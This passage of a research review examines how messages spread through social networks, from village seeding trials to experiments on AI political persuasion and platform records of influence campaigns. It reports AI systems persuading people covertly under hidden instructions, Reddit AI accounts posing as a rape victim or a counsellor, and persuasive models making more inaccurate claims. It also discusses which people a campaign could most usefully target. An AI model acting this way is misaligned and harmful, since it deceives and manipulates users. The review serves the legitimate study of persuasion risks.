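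In 33 villages whose social networks the researchers had already mapped, people tended to name as gossips those from whom news would travel widely, even after the analysis accounted for their number of friends. Talkativeness or charm may have mattered too. In Haryana, 46% of gossips said they interacted with others very often, compared with 26% of random seeds. About one gossip in eight was a woman, although women were even rarer among the random seeds, who were heads of households. A campaign that chose seeds this way would therefore directly contact mostly sociable men.

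The Haryana project also offers some evidence on whether cheap mass contact can replace well-chosen seeds. In some villages, parents in about 34 or 68 families per village who had already attended a camp received text reminders about their child's next vaccine, but attendance did not rise detectably. A report on the wider project by 3ie (2020), which funds evaluations of development programmes, described small effects only where a third of people received reminders. It put the cost of seeding gossips at $5 per additional fully immunized child.

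Banerjee and colleagues see these results as evidence against Akbarpour and colleagues' claim that a few extra random seeds can replace careful selection. The reminders are a weak test of that claim, because they concerned the recipient's own child, whereas the seeds had agreed to tell other people. The estimates were also imprecise. Banerjee and colleagues cite a closer comparison, an experiment about India's withdrawal of large banknotes, in which villagers learned considerably more when several gossips received the information than when everyone did. Writing to everyone maximizes direct exposure, but it may give people less reason to discuss the message.

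### Seeds with contacts in common

Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021), in *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, tested seeds chosen for complex contagion, in which people need to hear from several contacts before they adopt a practice. In each of 200 villages in Malawi, government advisers trained two farmers in pit planting, which means sowing maize in shallow pits that hold moisture. Almost nobody in the area planted this way.

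IPA's *Making Networks Work for Policy*, a summary by the organization that carried out the fieldwork, describes four ways of choosing the two farmers:

- The adviser chose them, as usual.
- A model of complex contagion chose two central farmers who were likely to have contacts in common.
- A model of simple contagion chose one central farmer and one who was typically less connected, to reach the periphery.
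- A cheaper version of the complex model used the distance between homes instead of social ties. It typically chose farmers who were close to each other but not central.

In the first season, adoption differed little between the groups. In the second, 3.8% of the other farmers had adopted pit planting in villages where the adviser chose, and adoption was 3.6 percentage points higher with either the complex or the simple model. By the third season, adoption was higher with the complex model than with the simple one, but only in villages where pit planting was little known at the start. At the end of the programme, 45% of the villages where the adviser chose still had no household using the method.

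Most of the gains came from households with ties to both trained farmers. These households were 8.4 percentage points more likely than households with ties to neither to have heard of pit planting in the first season, and 3.9 points more likely to adopt it in the second. Beaman and colleagues conclude that many farmers need to learn from more than one person before they change what they do.

IPA's percentages imply that about 34% of households with ties to both farmers had heard of pit planting, but only about 8% adopted it the following season. Measuring exposure by adoption would therefore miss most of the people who heard the message. The choice of model also affects whom the message reaches. Two central farmers with the same friends expose those friends twice, while pairing a central farmer with a peripheral one spreads exposure more widely.

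### A seeding algorithm among homeless young people

In most of these trials, people or simple rules chose the seeds. In *Pilot Testing an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm That Selects Homeless Youth Peer Leaders*, Rice, Petering and colleagues (2016) used an algorithm to choose 11 peer leaders from a group of homeless young people. The leaders attended a day of training and seven weekly sessions, and encouraged others to get tested for HIV.

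The share of participants who had taken a test in the past six months rose from 57.9% at the start to 82.4% after one month and was 76.3% after three, while condom use hardly changed. These are before-and-after figures for a single group, so something other than the peer leaders could explain the increase. The group also shrank from 62 participants at the start to 48 after one month and 38 after three.

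The pilot did measure exposure. After one month, 72.0% of participants said they had spoken with a peer leader about HIV prevention, and 61.5% said so after three months. Even in a small group with about one peer leader for every five other people, a substantial minority reported no such conversation. The true share of people who had no such conversation may be larger if people with few friends were more likely to drop out.

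*Clinical trial of an AI-augmented intervention for HIV prevention in youth* (2020) reports a later test of this approach with 713 homeless young people in a large US city. An algorithm chose the peer leaders in some groups, the usual method of picking the young people with the most ties was used in others, and the rest had no intervention. Key risk behaviours fell significantly only in the groups where the algorithm chose the leaders. This is the most direct field test of influence maximization, and it suggests that looking at the whole network can work better than picking the people with the most ties. But finding a significant change in one group and no significant change in another does not by itself show that the two differ.

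The average can also improve even if the seeds never reach some people, such as the minority that the greedy algorithm missed in the simulations by Tsang and colleagues. The algorithm in the trial chose only the messengers, and the conversations were between people who often already knew each other.

### Who central seeding missed

The most detailed evidence on who misses a message comes from Mali. Beaman and Dillon (2017), in *Diffusion of Agricultural Information within Social Networks*, arranged training on composting for four farmers in each of 52 villages. They chose the farmers at random in 23 villages, by degree in 15 and by betweenness in 14. Each of the four also received three calendars with composting instructions to give to other households. About a month later, interviewers recorded who had a calendar and gave a ten-question quiz. The researchers treated the men of each household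 as one unit and the women as another.

The calendars make it possible to trace who received something from a seed. Excluding the trained farmers, 23% of the men's groups received one, compared with 5% of the women's. On average, women received only two of the twelve calendars the farmers gave away in each village, although about half of the farmers were supposed to be women. Even among people with a direct tie to a trained farmer, women had a 13% chance of receiving a calendar, while men had a 40% chance.

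The knowledge gap between women and men differed across the three kinds of villages. Average knowledge did not differ detectably, although the estimate for betweenness was too imprecise to rule out a difference of two points out of ten.

| | Random seeds | Seeds chosen by degree | Seeds chosen by betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average households per village | 35 | 42 | 24 |
| Women's average distance from the nearest seed, in steps | 1.93 | 1.98 | 1.73 |
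| Men's average distance from the nearest seed, in steps | 1.68 | 1.72 | 1.39 |
| Women's score relative to men's, compared with random villages | 0 | +0.45 points | −0.57 points |

Beaman and Dillon conclude that women knew less where betweenness determined the seeds than in either of the other groups. The evidence is much stronger for the comparison with degree (p = 0.003) than for the one with random seeds (p = 0.10). Both tests compare the gap between women and men, so part of the difference could come from men knowing more. The World Bank page *The friends of my friends…don't know much about composting* describes the methods as equally efficient but not equally fair.

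Women in the betweenness villages were closer to a seed than women elsewhere, so distance does not explain why they lost out. They seem to have learned less from their ties to seeds. Those with a direct tie to a seed scored about 1.7 points lower than women with a direct tie to a random seed, after adjusting for the seeds' own knowledge. Beaman and Dillon suggest that women may have had difficulty using their ties to such people. A network map that treated all ties alike would therefore have overstated how much of the message reached women.

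Some men missed out too. In the betweenness villages, men gained more if their contacts were themselves well connected, which is measured by eigenvector centrality. A man one standard deviation higher on this measure gained 0.95 points more than he would have with random seeds. There was no clear pattern by number of ties, so the men who missed out had less well-connected contacts but not necessarily fewer friends.

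It is less clear that betweenness itself was responsible. The researchers chose seeds using a survey that linked people only to households. When they later measured men's and women's positions separately, the seeds chosen by degree had the highest betweenness, while those chosen by betweenness had especially high eigenvector centrality. Beaman and Dillon therefore attribute their findings to central seeds in general.

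In the degree villages, the researchers also deliberately chose two seeds with many ties among women and two with many ties among men. This difference may matter as much, because it might explain why women did relatively well there. If so, reserving places for people with many ties among women would matter more than the choice of centrality measure. The betweenness villages were also smaller and received their training a year later than the degree villages. The analysis adjusted for both differences, but there were too few villages to rule out their influence entirely.

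The women whom the farmers missed were at a disadvantage because they did not get useful advice. If the message had been manipulative, they would have been better protected, and the harm would have fallen on men close to the centre of the village.

*Diffusion of treatment in social networks and mass drug administration* (Chami, Kontoleon and colleagues, 2017) is an observational study that followed the distribution of deworming drugs in 17 Ugandan villages for a month. The seeds were two volunteers per village, whom the villagers had chosen and who were supposed to offer drugs to every home. They never approached 1,011 of 3,415 households, and in 85% of those no eligible person knew that drugs were available. News of the drugs had hardly spread from the homes the volunteers visited to those they skipped.

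Volunteers reached between 23% and 94% of households, depending on the village, and this share was unrelated to how central the volunteers were. It was higher where the volunteers' friends were also friends with one another. At the 90th percentile of this clustering, volunteers reached an estimated 78% of households, compared with 69% at the 10th percentile. But in every village the volunteers had more ties than the average household, so the study provides little evidence about how peripheral seeds would have done.

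### Why hubs work in some networks and not in others

*The Influence "Paradox"* (2026) offers one explanation for the mixed results. Hsiao and Christakis argue that starting with the best-connected people works less well when a network's ties are concentrated on a few hubs, especially if the behaviour needs reinforcement.

The simulations used networks of 100 people with an average of seven ties each. A person adopted a behaviour once at least 15% of their contacts had, so someone with six contacts needed one adopter among them and someone with seven needed two. The campaign started with the best-connected tenth of the population. Everyone eventually adopted the behaviour when ties formed at random, but only slightly more than half did when the same number of ties was concentrated on hubs.

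In the simulations, greater concentration gave hubs more ties to peripheral people and fewer to other hubs. Adoption fell, apparently because peripheral people heard from a hub but had few other contacts to reinforce the message. Hsiao and Christakis call this a "wide but shallow spread". Kim and colleagues had suspected almost the reverse problem, that hubs were too closely tied to one another.

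A health campaign that persuades few people has done poorly, but it may still have exposed many. Suppose people adopt a behaviour only after two of their contacts have, and a hub has 20 contacts who do not know one another. Seeding the hub informs 20 people but persuades none, while seeding two members of a group of five close friends informs only the other three but persuades them all. In a trial that measured adoption, seeding the friends would look better, although seeding the hub exposed almost seven times as many people.

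The disadvantage of hubs may disappear for messages that need little reinforcement. In the fitted results, the hubs' advantage over random seeds shrinks as concentration increases only if people need more than about 12% of their contacts to adopt first. Below that level, the advantage grows slightly. News and rumours may well fall below it, so the paradox describes the spread of demanding behaviour better than the spread of a false claim.

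Hsiao and Christakis also looked for the pattern in the 32-village Honduran trial, using the nine villages per product where Kim and colleagues had started with the best-connected people. They treated chlorine as the product that required more reinforcement, partly because fewer people adopted it. Villages with higher estimates of concentration had lower chlorine adoption. For multivitamins, the relationship was slightly positive, mainly because of one village.

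For these estimates, the researchers fitted a power law, in which the share of people with x ties is proportional to x^−α. They took a larger α to mean that ties were more concentrated, but the formula implies the opposite. If α is 2, people with 100 ties are one hundredth as common as people with 10, but if α is 3, they are only one thousandth as common. Unless the researchers reversed the scale, the chlorine result would mean that the best-connected seeds did better where ties were more concentrated. The simulations don't have this problem, because their parameter sets how strongly new members prefer people who already have many ties, so the explanation rests mainly on the simulations.

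Differences in network structure also only partly explain why the results varied. In Malawi, the complex model chose central farmers with shared contacts, which provided reinforcement that choosing people only by their number of ties might not. In India, villagers picked people who liked to talk. In Mali, the four trained farmers represented more than a tenth of the households in a typical village. Even when these farmers were chosen at random, most people were within two steps of one of them, so better selection could do little to raise the average.

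### From village programmes to covert AI persuasion

The people who spread these messages knew they were helping a programme. In Haryana, about 18% of those the researchers approached refused, and the rest received reminders for a year. In Malawi, lead farmers could earn a small gift by adopting pit planting themselves. A covert campaign would have to rely on people who did not know they were helping it. They might pass on its messages less often because nobody had asked them to, or more often if the messages made them angry or afraid.

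The programmes also offered things people had reason to want, such as vitamins, vaccines and a chance to win a phone. People may resist a political falsehood more strongly, and someone with many contacts risks more embarrassment by repeating it. On the other hand, a claim is easier to pass on than a skill. In a comment on the 32-village trial, Elwert (2015) argued that research on how people pass on practical health skills must take place in real offline settings. People need no training to repeat a false claim, so it might spread more like news of the raffle than like pit planting.

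Most of the evidence comes from small places where people meet face to face. In the 32-village trial, the largest village had 541 participants, and the best-connected seeds were named by only about twice as many people as random seeds were. Online, a hub can have thousands of times as many followers as an ordinary account, so the fact that moderately popular villagers did not outperform random ones is weak evidence about celebrities or large accounts.

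AI conversation could also change the role of the seed. In the HIV trial, software selected the peer leaders, but people still had to pass on the message. An AI agent could speak directly to the women whom the farmers in Mali missed, or to the households that the Ugandan volunteers never visited. The barriers that kept relayed messages from people on the periphery would then protect them less.

Adoption is a poor measure of exposure in all these cases. Many villagers can discuss a raffle even if only three people call. Tickets and calendars were also in limited supply, whereas people can repeat a rumour as often as they like. Redemptions, calls, vaccinations and quiz scores do not measure how many times each person heard a message, so they cannot show whether central people received many more copies than everyone else.

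## Persuasion experiments: what an exposure to AI does

Persuasion experiments provide the best evidence on what one exposure does, although most of them pay people to have conversations they might otherwise avoid.

### The effect of one conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model that argued for one side, and rated it again. On average, a conversation moved opinion 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation. With one model, conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word written message, and with another it was 52% more persuasive. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

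A shift of 9.4 points is an average, not the percentage of people who changed sides. It could come from everyone moving 9.4 points, or from one person in ten moving 94 points.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues and researched them in advance. The study measured effects against a chat with AI about a non-political topic.

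| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI's own effect was therefore about 13 points. Much of its lead over the debaters seems to come from writing more, since its replies averaged 294 words and theirs averaged 54. When the researchers limited AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

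Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. A campaign that wanted opinions to last until an election might therefore contact the same people repeatedly, which would increase their exposure, or wait until shortly before the vote. Nobody has yet shown that repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

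AI can also change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. They found no evidence that AI's effects on attitudes were correlated with its effects on behaviour, so a shift in opinion doesn't reliably predict action.

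### The effect in ordinary use

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion that people had not asked for. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use a custom-built chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users had an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

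Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely opinions vary), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point in the covert campaign and 21 points in the open conversation. Of every 1,000 people assigned the covert chatbot, about 600 heard about basic income from it at least once, but the campaign had a net gain of about 10 supporters, and the true number could be zero. Counting everyone exposed as persuaded would overstate the effect about sixtyfold.

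The other 400 never heard the message, even though the researchers paid participants to have ten conversations a week and added features that encouraged talk about the economy. Low exposure explains only part of the small effect. Among people who heard the chatbot argue its side, the estimated shift was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

More exposure did not increase persuasion either. Velez and colleagues used participants' earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded. This range is too narrow to show what happens when someone hears a claim dozens of times. The covert remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation,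 compared with 212 in the open conversation. Counting a passing remark and a long argument as one exposure each would hide much of the difference between them.

The experiment may understate what a determined campaign could do. The chatbot had instructions to be brief and to stay silent if no opening arose, whereas an influence operation's agents could start conversations themselves. But the experiment may also overstate the effect, because the researchers chose an issue on which they expected opinions to be easy to change.

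### Personalization, training and information

In the levers experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring arguments to the individual. They gave the model the person's initial opinion and reasons, trained it on conversations labelled with personal details, or used a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. The average gain in persuasion was less than half a point, much smaller than the gains from other changes.

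| Change | Gain, in points |
|---|---|
| Personalization | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a model trained to predict persuasion (open-source models) | 2.32 |
| A later version of GPT-4o with different training | 3.50 |

Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.30 points, so personalization added about as much as one or two extra claims. More persuasive systems also tended to be less accurate. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

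Other evidence on personalization is thinner and more mixed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had tested it. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one study but not in another, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. A chatbot without a profile can still adapt to what a person tells it, so the levers experiments mainly measured how much it helps to know about someone in advance. That knowledge might matter more in a one-way message.

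Even if personalization adds little, it may matter whom a campaign contacts, because the same argument can move some people much more than others. In the levers experiments, the average effect was 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed, compared with 9.4 overall. Contacting only opponents would therefore gain 5.8 more points per conversation, about 13 times the gain from personalization, and the campaign would need to know only whether each person disagrees.

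Part of that advantage arises because people who already agree can't move much further on the scale. A campaign that wanted its supporters to vote or protest might prefer to contact them. The results therefore weaken the case for detailed profiling, but not the case for targeting people by their opinions, which would still concentrate exposure in like-minded communities.

### Who moved more

The finding that opponents move more has only partly held up elsewhere. In the comparison with human persuaders, AI's lead was 8.7 points among people with relatively low initial agreement and 3.7 among those with relatively high agreement. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that this difference, too, may partly reflect how much room each group had to change. In the basic-income experiment, where the AI argued against everyone who had a view, people with stronger views were no easier to move than those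 near the middle. In the open conversation they may have been harder to move, though that result depended on the method of analysis. Mild opponents may therefore be better targets than committed ones.

In the same experiment, the group that moved more depended on the method of persuasion. The open conversation moved supporters of basic income more than opponents (0.42 standard deviations compared with 0.22). Covert persuasion moved opponents more than supporters (0.057 compared with 0.022), probably in part because the chatbot could more easily slip in arguments for the policy than against it. A campaign that used the results of one method to choose targets for the other could pick the wrong group.

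Trust in AI may affect how much it persuades people, but the field evidence is weak. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which people who distrusted AI were harder for it to persuade. Velez and colleagues found a larger covert effect among people who trusted their chatbot (0.060 compared with 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

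AI's lead over human persuaders was modestly larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points). This does not show that less informed people are easier to persuade in general, because it compares AI only with human persuaders. None of the other 12 traits tested, including demographic and political ones, reliably changed AI's lead. These experiments therefore give a campaign little reason to select people by age or another demographic trait just because they might be easier to persuade.

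### When people know who is persuading them

Telling people that they are talking to AI seems to make little difference to how much it persuades them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Opinions moved by similar amounts, 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with a prominent AI label, probably because almost everyone had already realized that it was a chatbot. When the researchers also revealed the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points. The reduction did not detectably depend on people's initial support for the policy.

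A general warning may work almost as well. Orchinik and Rand told some of their 3,208 American participants that people can instruct language models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. This warning reduced the change in opinion by about half. Also telling participants which side the model would argue for made no detectable difference.

People who saw the chatbot's instructions also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge descriptions of political outreach. In both countries, people rated outreach by AI worse than outreach by humans on five of six measures, including acceptability and trust in the organization, but not on willingness to take part. Because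 people were judging descriptions, the results do not show how many would end a real conversation.

Even covert persuasion can damage a chatbot's reputation. Users of the covert chatbot in the basic-income experiment were somewhat more likely than others to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Their use did not detectably fall during the experiment. An operator of disposable accounts has less reputation to lose than a chatbot company, so that risk would probably restrain it less.

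### The Reddit experiment

The experiment closest to a real covert campaign took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Anyone who finds a reply convincing can award it a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written replies there without telling users. Their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), compares three kinds of AI reply with ordinary replies.

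| Type of reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI with a profile of the poster | 18% |
| AI that saw only the post | 17% |
| AI trained on earlier successful replies | 9% |
| Human replies | 3% |

Another language model built each profile by inferring the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The profile made almost no difference, in line with the levers experiments, but the test was too small to rule out a useful gain from personalization. If the three AI conditions had about 160 posts each, the gap between 18% and 17% is about two deltas.

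The comparison with humans is less reliable than the one between types of AI. The researchers randomly assigned posts among the AI conditions, but not between AI and human replies. Their system skipped posts that required recent knowledge and chose the best of 16 drafts for each reply. The researchers left out 583 of the 1,061 posts because they were later deleted, which could have distorted the results if deletion was related to how the discussion went.

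A delta is also a weak measure of persuasion. Everyone who posted had asked for counterarguments, and a public acknowledgement does not show whether the person still held the new view a week later. The researchers did not measure the effect on other people who read the discussion, so the experiment cannot show how many people were exposed or what positions they held in a social network.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the users had not given informed consent and that the accounts broke the forum's rules. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment had ended. The moderators complained to the university, which formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended publication. The university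 later said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

The false identities also make the results harder to interpret. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 comments from the experiment and found that 43% claimed a personal, professional or social identity. The released data do not include each comment's experimental condition, so nobody outside the project can tell how much the deltas were due to invented experience rather than better argument. An influence operation could use the same deception, but a lawful campaign could not expect the same results without it.

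### The missing experiment on networks

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned AI persuasion to people at different positions in a social network, or to have measured how often recipients repeated it to friends. Simulations have placed AI persuaders in networks of other AI agents, but they cannot show what people would pass on.

*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing AI persuasion in a social network. In live sessions with 10 to 28 people, 1,265 participants rated political statements, saw three other responses and could change their ratings. They then chose whom to follow. For some participants, one of the three responses came from a bot that adapted accurate information to their likely news sources and style of argument. The beliefs of participants who saw the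 bot's response moved 0.35 points towards the truth on a five-point scale, compared with 0.10 for those who saw only human responses.

About 70% of participants who had a bot followed it at least once. They also chose to follow people with more accurate beliefs than those the comparison group followed. An AI agent may therefore change both what people think and whom they listen to, which would affect their later exposure to everyone else. But each participant had their own bot and saw the same number of responses, so the experiment had no hubs or periphery to compare. It also had no generic bot, so it cannot show how much personalization contributed.

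Two other experiments put people and AI in groups together but do not test a persuasion campaign. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026), participants revised statements and passed them on in a five-by-five grid, a network without hubs. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) varied the share and behaviour of AI agents among 127 human participants who were trying to reach shared descriptions.

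The effects measured in people exposed to AI directly cannot be assumed to hold for people who hear its arguments secondhand. In the comparison with human experts, all the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages can be unusually effective within existing relationships. But a friend relaying the AI's argument would leave out most of it. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a friend might repeat only one.

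## Platform records: who has received influence campaigns and false news

Social media records, unlike persuasion experiments, can show who receives a campaign's messages in ordinary life. The most detailed records predate conversational AI, and most show which posts were available in people's feeds rather than which ones they read.

### Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, linked a survey of 1,496 Americans to their Twitter accounts. They collected all posts and retweets from the eight months before the 2016 election by the accounts each person followed, then picked out those that came from accounts Twitter had identified as Russian. About 63% of the sample had at least one such post in their feed, but a few people had most of them. The averages below are calculated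 from the published totals.

| Part of the sample | People | Share of Russian posts | Average per person over eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed 1% | 15 | 70% | About 32,000 |
| Next 9% | 135 | 28% | About 1,400 |
| Remaining 90% | 1,346 | 2% | About 10 |

In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median person had no Russian posts in any week of that month.

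Most of this exposure came through retweets, which made up 75% to 80% of exposures by election day. People seldom followed the Russian accounts directly, but they followed ordinary accounts that retweeted the posts. How much a person received therefore depended largely on what the accounts they followed retweeted.

Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. Exposure was so concentrated that a few heavy users could distort these averages, but party identification still predicted exposure when Eady and colleagues used a logarithmic scale, which gives extreme cases less weight, and adjusted for demographics and social media use. They found no similar peak among strong Democrats.

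### Posts in a feed and posts that people read

Eady and colleagues call their measure "potential exposure" because they could not tell which posts people saw. They collected 1.2 billion posts, or more than 3,000 per person per day, and hardly anyone reads that many. The measure also leaves out anything that reached people from accounts they did not follow.

Potential exposure probably exaggerates differences between people who follow many accounts and people who follow few. Suppose one person follows 2,000 accounts, another follows 200, and each reads 100 posts a day. If 1% of the posts in each feed are Russian, both people read one Russian post a day, although the first has ten times the potential exposure. Actual exposure may therefore have been less concentrated than the potential exposure in the table.

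Published totals for the same operation vary widely because they measure different things. Twitter reported 1.4 million direct interactions with the Russian content, such as likes and retweets, and 288 million views over two and a half months. Eady and colleagues estimated that 32 million Americans had at least one Russian post in their feeds over eight months. None of these totals measures how much any one person received.

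Studies of more recent campaigns also often lack data on who saw the content. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026) examined 3,321 TikTok videos about China from 204 foreign influencer accounts and found that these videos got more views, likes, shares and comments than videos from state media. Those counts do not show who watched the videos or whether a small group accounted for most of the views.

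### What the null result can rule out

Eady and colleagues also tested whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds changed their views more between April and October 2016. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight issues, their ideology or how far apart they thought the candidates were. For all but one of 18 outcomes, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. They found no relationship with voting either. Their model predicted that exposure lowered the vote for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78.

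These results make a large effect on the people in the sample unlikely, but they do not rule out a small one. The limit of 0.2 standard deviations is about six times the effect that Velez and colleagues measured for eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot. Exposure was also not random, so other differences between people with more and less exposure could have hidden an effect.

The estimates depend mostly on heavily exposed people, who tended to be strong Republicans and already likely to support Trump. Eady and colleagues caution that the relationship might have differed if the posts had reached other people. Their study also covers only Twitter and does not measure the effects of hacked documents or of the later public debate about Russian interference, which may have damaged trust in elections even among people who never saw a Russian post.

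### Concentrated sharing and concentrated exposure

A few people can do most of the sharing even when exposure is spread evenly. If one account posts ten false stories to 1,000 followers, it does all the sharing, but every follower receives the same ten stories. The reverse can also happen. If 1,000 accounts post one story each and all have the same single follower, sharing is equal but that person receives all the exposure.

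Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, measured fake news sharing among 664,391 registered US voters during the 2020 election. They counted a link as fake news if it led to an outlet that imitates news organizations but lacks their editorial standards. The 2,107 people they call supersharers, 0.3% of the panel, posted 80% of these links.

About 5.2% of the panel followed at least one supersharer. For the average follower, 4.1% of the political news from accounts they followed came from fake news sources, compared with 1.7% for the average panel member. Supersharers supplied about a quarter of the fake news available to their average follower and were the only source for 11% of their followers. But among the tenth of the panel with the highest proportion of fake news in their feeds, only 22% followed a supersharer, so most of this group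 must have received it from other accounts.

The 5.2% figure probably understates how many people supersharers reached. It counts only direct followers, although followers can pass a post on. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues compare the 5.2% with an estimate that 3.4% of Americans on Twitter followed a Russian account in 2016, yet 63% of Eady and colleagues' sample had a Russian post in their feed. The 5.2% figure also counts only supersharers within the panel, which covers about 3% of adult US Twitter users, according to the *Supplementary Materials for Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (2024). Many people therefore probably followed supersharers whom the researchers could not identify.

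Removing these accounts would have reduced the sharing of fake news more than exposure to it. The researchers calculated that if Twitter had suspended the supersharers it could have identified in August 2020, the panel would have shared about 67% less fake news over the next three months. Removing all 2,107 would have cut the fake news available to their average follower by only about 24%, and people who did not follow them would have benefited less, if at all.

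Supersharers were well connected but not celebrities. The median supersharer had 1,148 followers, compared with 163 for the median panel member, and ranked in the 86th percentile for their followers' combined follower count. Supersharers were 58 years old on average, 17 years older than the panel average, and 59% were women. About three quarters of their posts were retweets, so they could do much of a campaign's resharing without being part of it.

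Facebook data from the same election also suggest that a few active people can reach many others by passing posts along. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, traced about a billion posts. According to Reissman, in *A New Study Uncovers How Information Spread on Facebook*, more than 110 million users published or reshared them. Misinformation depended more on a small number of active users and passed through long chains of people, but it still reached millions. Other content spread mainly from Pages, which broadcast to many followers at once.

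Exposure to fake news can be concentrated too. *Stop the [Image] Steal* (2022) cites a study of the 2016 election in which 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news, and an even smaller group did most of the sharing. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* describes exposure to misinformation as very low and concentrated, and argues that the larger problem may be that some people see little reliable public-affairs news.

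### Are people's friends easier to influence?

If the people who respond most to a campaign have many ties, targeting them would reach some of the same users as targeting hubs. *The Susceptibility Paradox in Online Social Influence* (Luceri, Ye and colleagues, 2024) found some overlap. On average, Twitter users' friends were more likely than the users themselves to share links they had been exposed to.

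The researchers used posts from 2020 about the US election and COVID-19. They could not see what appeared in each feed, so they assumed that once a user had retweeted, quoted or replied to an account, the user was exposed to everything it posted afterwards. They then calculated each user's influence-driven adoption rate:

adoption rate = (links shared after exposure) / (all links the user was exposed to)

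If a user was exposed to 1,000 links and later shared seven of them, the rate is 0.007. Two users counted as friends if each had interacted with the other.

In the election data, the average rate was 0.007 for users and 0.008 for their friends. About 54% of users had a lower rate than their friends' average. The paradox was even weaker in a network based only on retweets, where the figure was 50.1%.

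The paradox arises because people with many friends appear in many other people's lists of friends. The paper defines the friends' average as:

friends' average = Σ kᵢsᵢ / Σ kᵢ

Here kᵢ is the number of friends that person i has and sᵢ is their adoption rate. Suppose one person has three friends and a rate of 4%, and each of those friends has no other friends and a rate of 0%. The average rate is 1%, but the friends' average is 2% because the person with the high rate counts three times. By this definition, friends have a higher average exactly when people with more friends tend to have higher rates. Luceri and colleagues found a weak tendency of this kind, with a rank correlation of 0.18 in the election data.

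The size of the gap is uncertain. The researchers compared the real network with a version in which they shuffled the ties but kept everyone's number of friends the same. By the formula, shuffling should not have changed the friends' average, but the paper reports that it rose from 0.008 to 0.019. The researchers may have calculated the averages differently from how they describe.

The clustering of similar people is a stronger result than the paradox. The average rate of a user's friends explained 36% of the variation between users in the election data and 28% in the COVID-19 data. If ties were randomly reassigned, almost 80% of users would have a lower rate than their friends' average. The actual share was much lower because users tended to have friends with similar rates. A campaign that targeted responsive people would therefore often also reach their similarly responsive friends.

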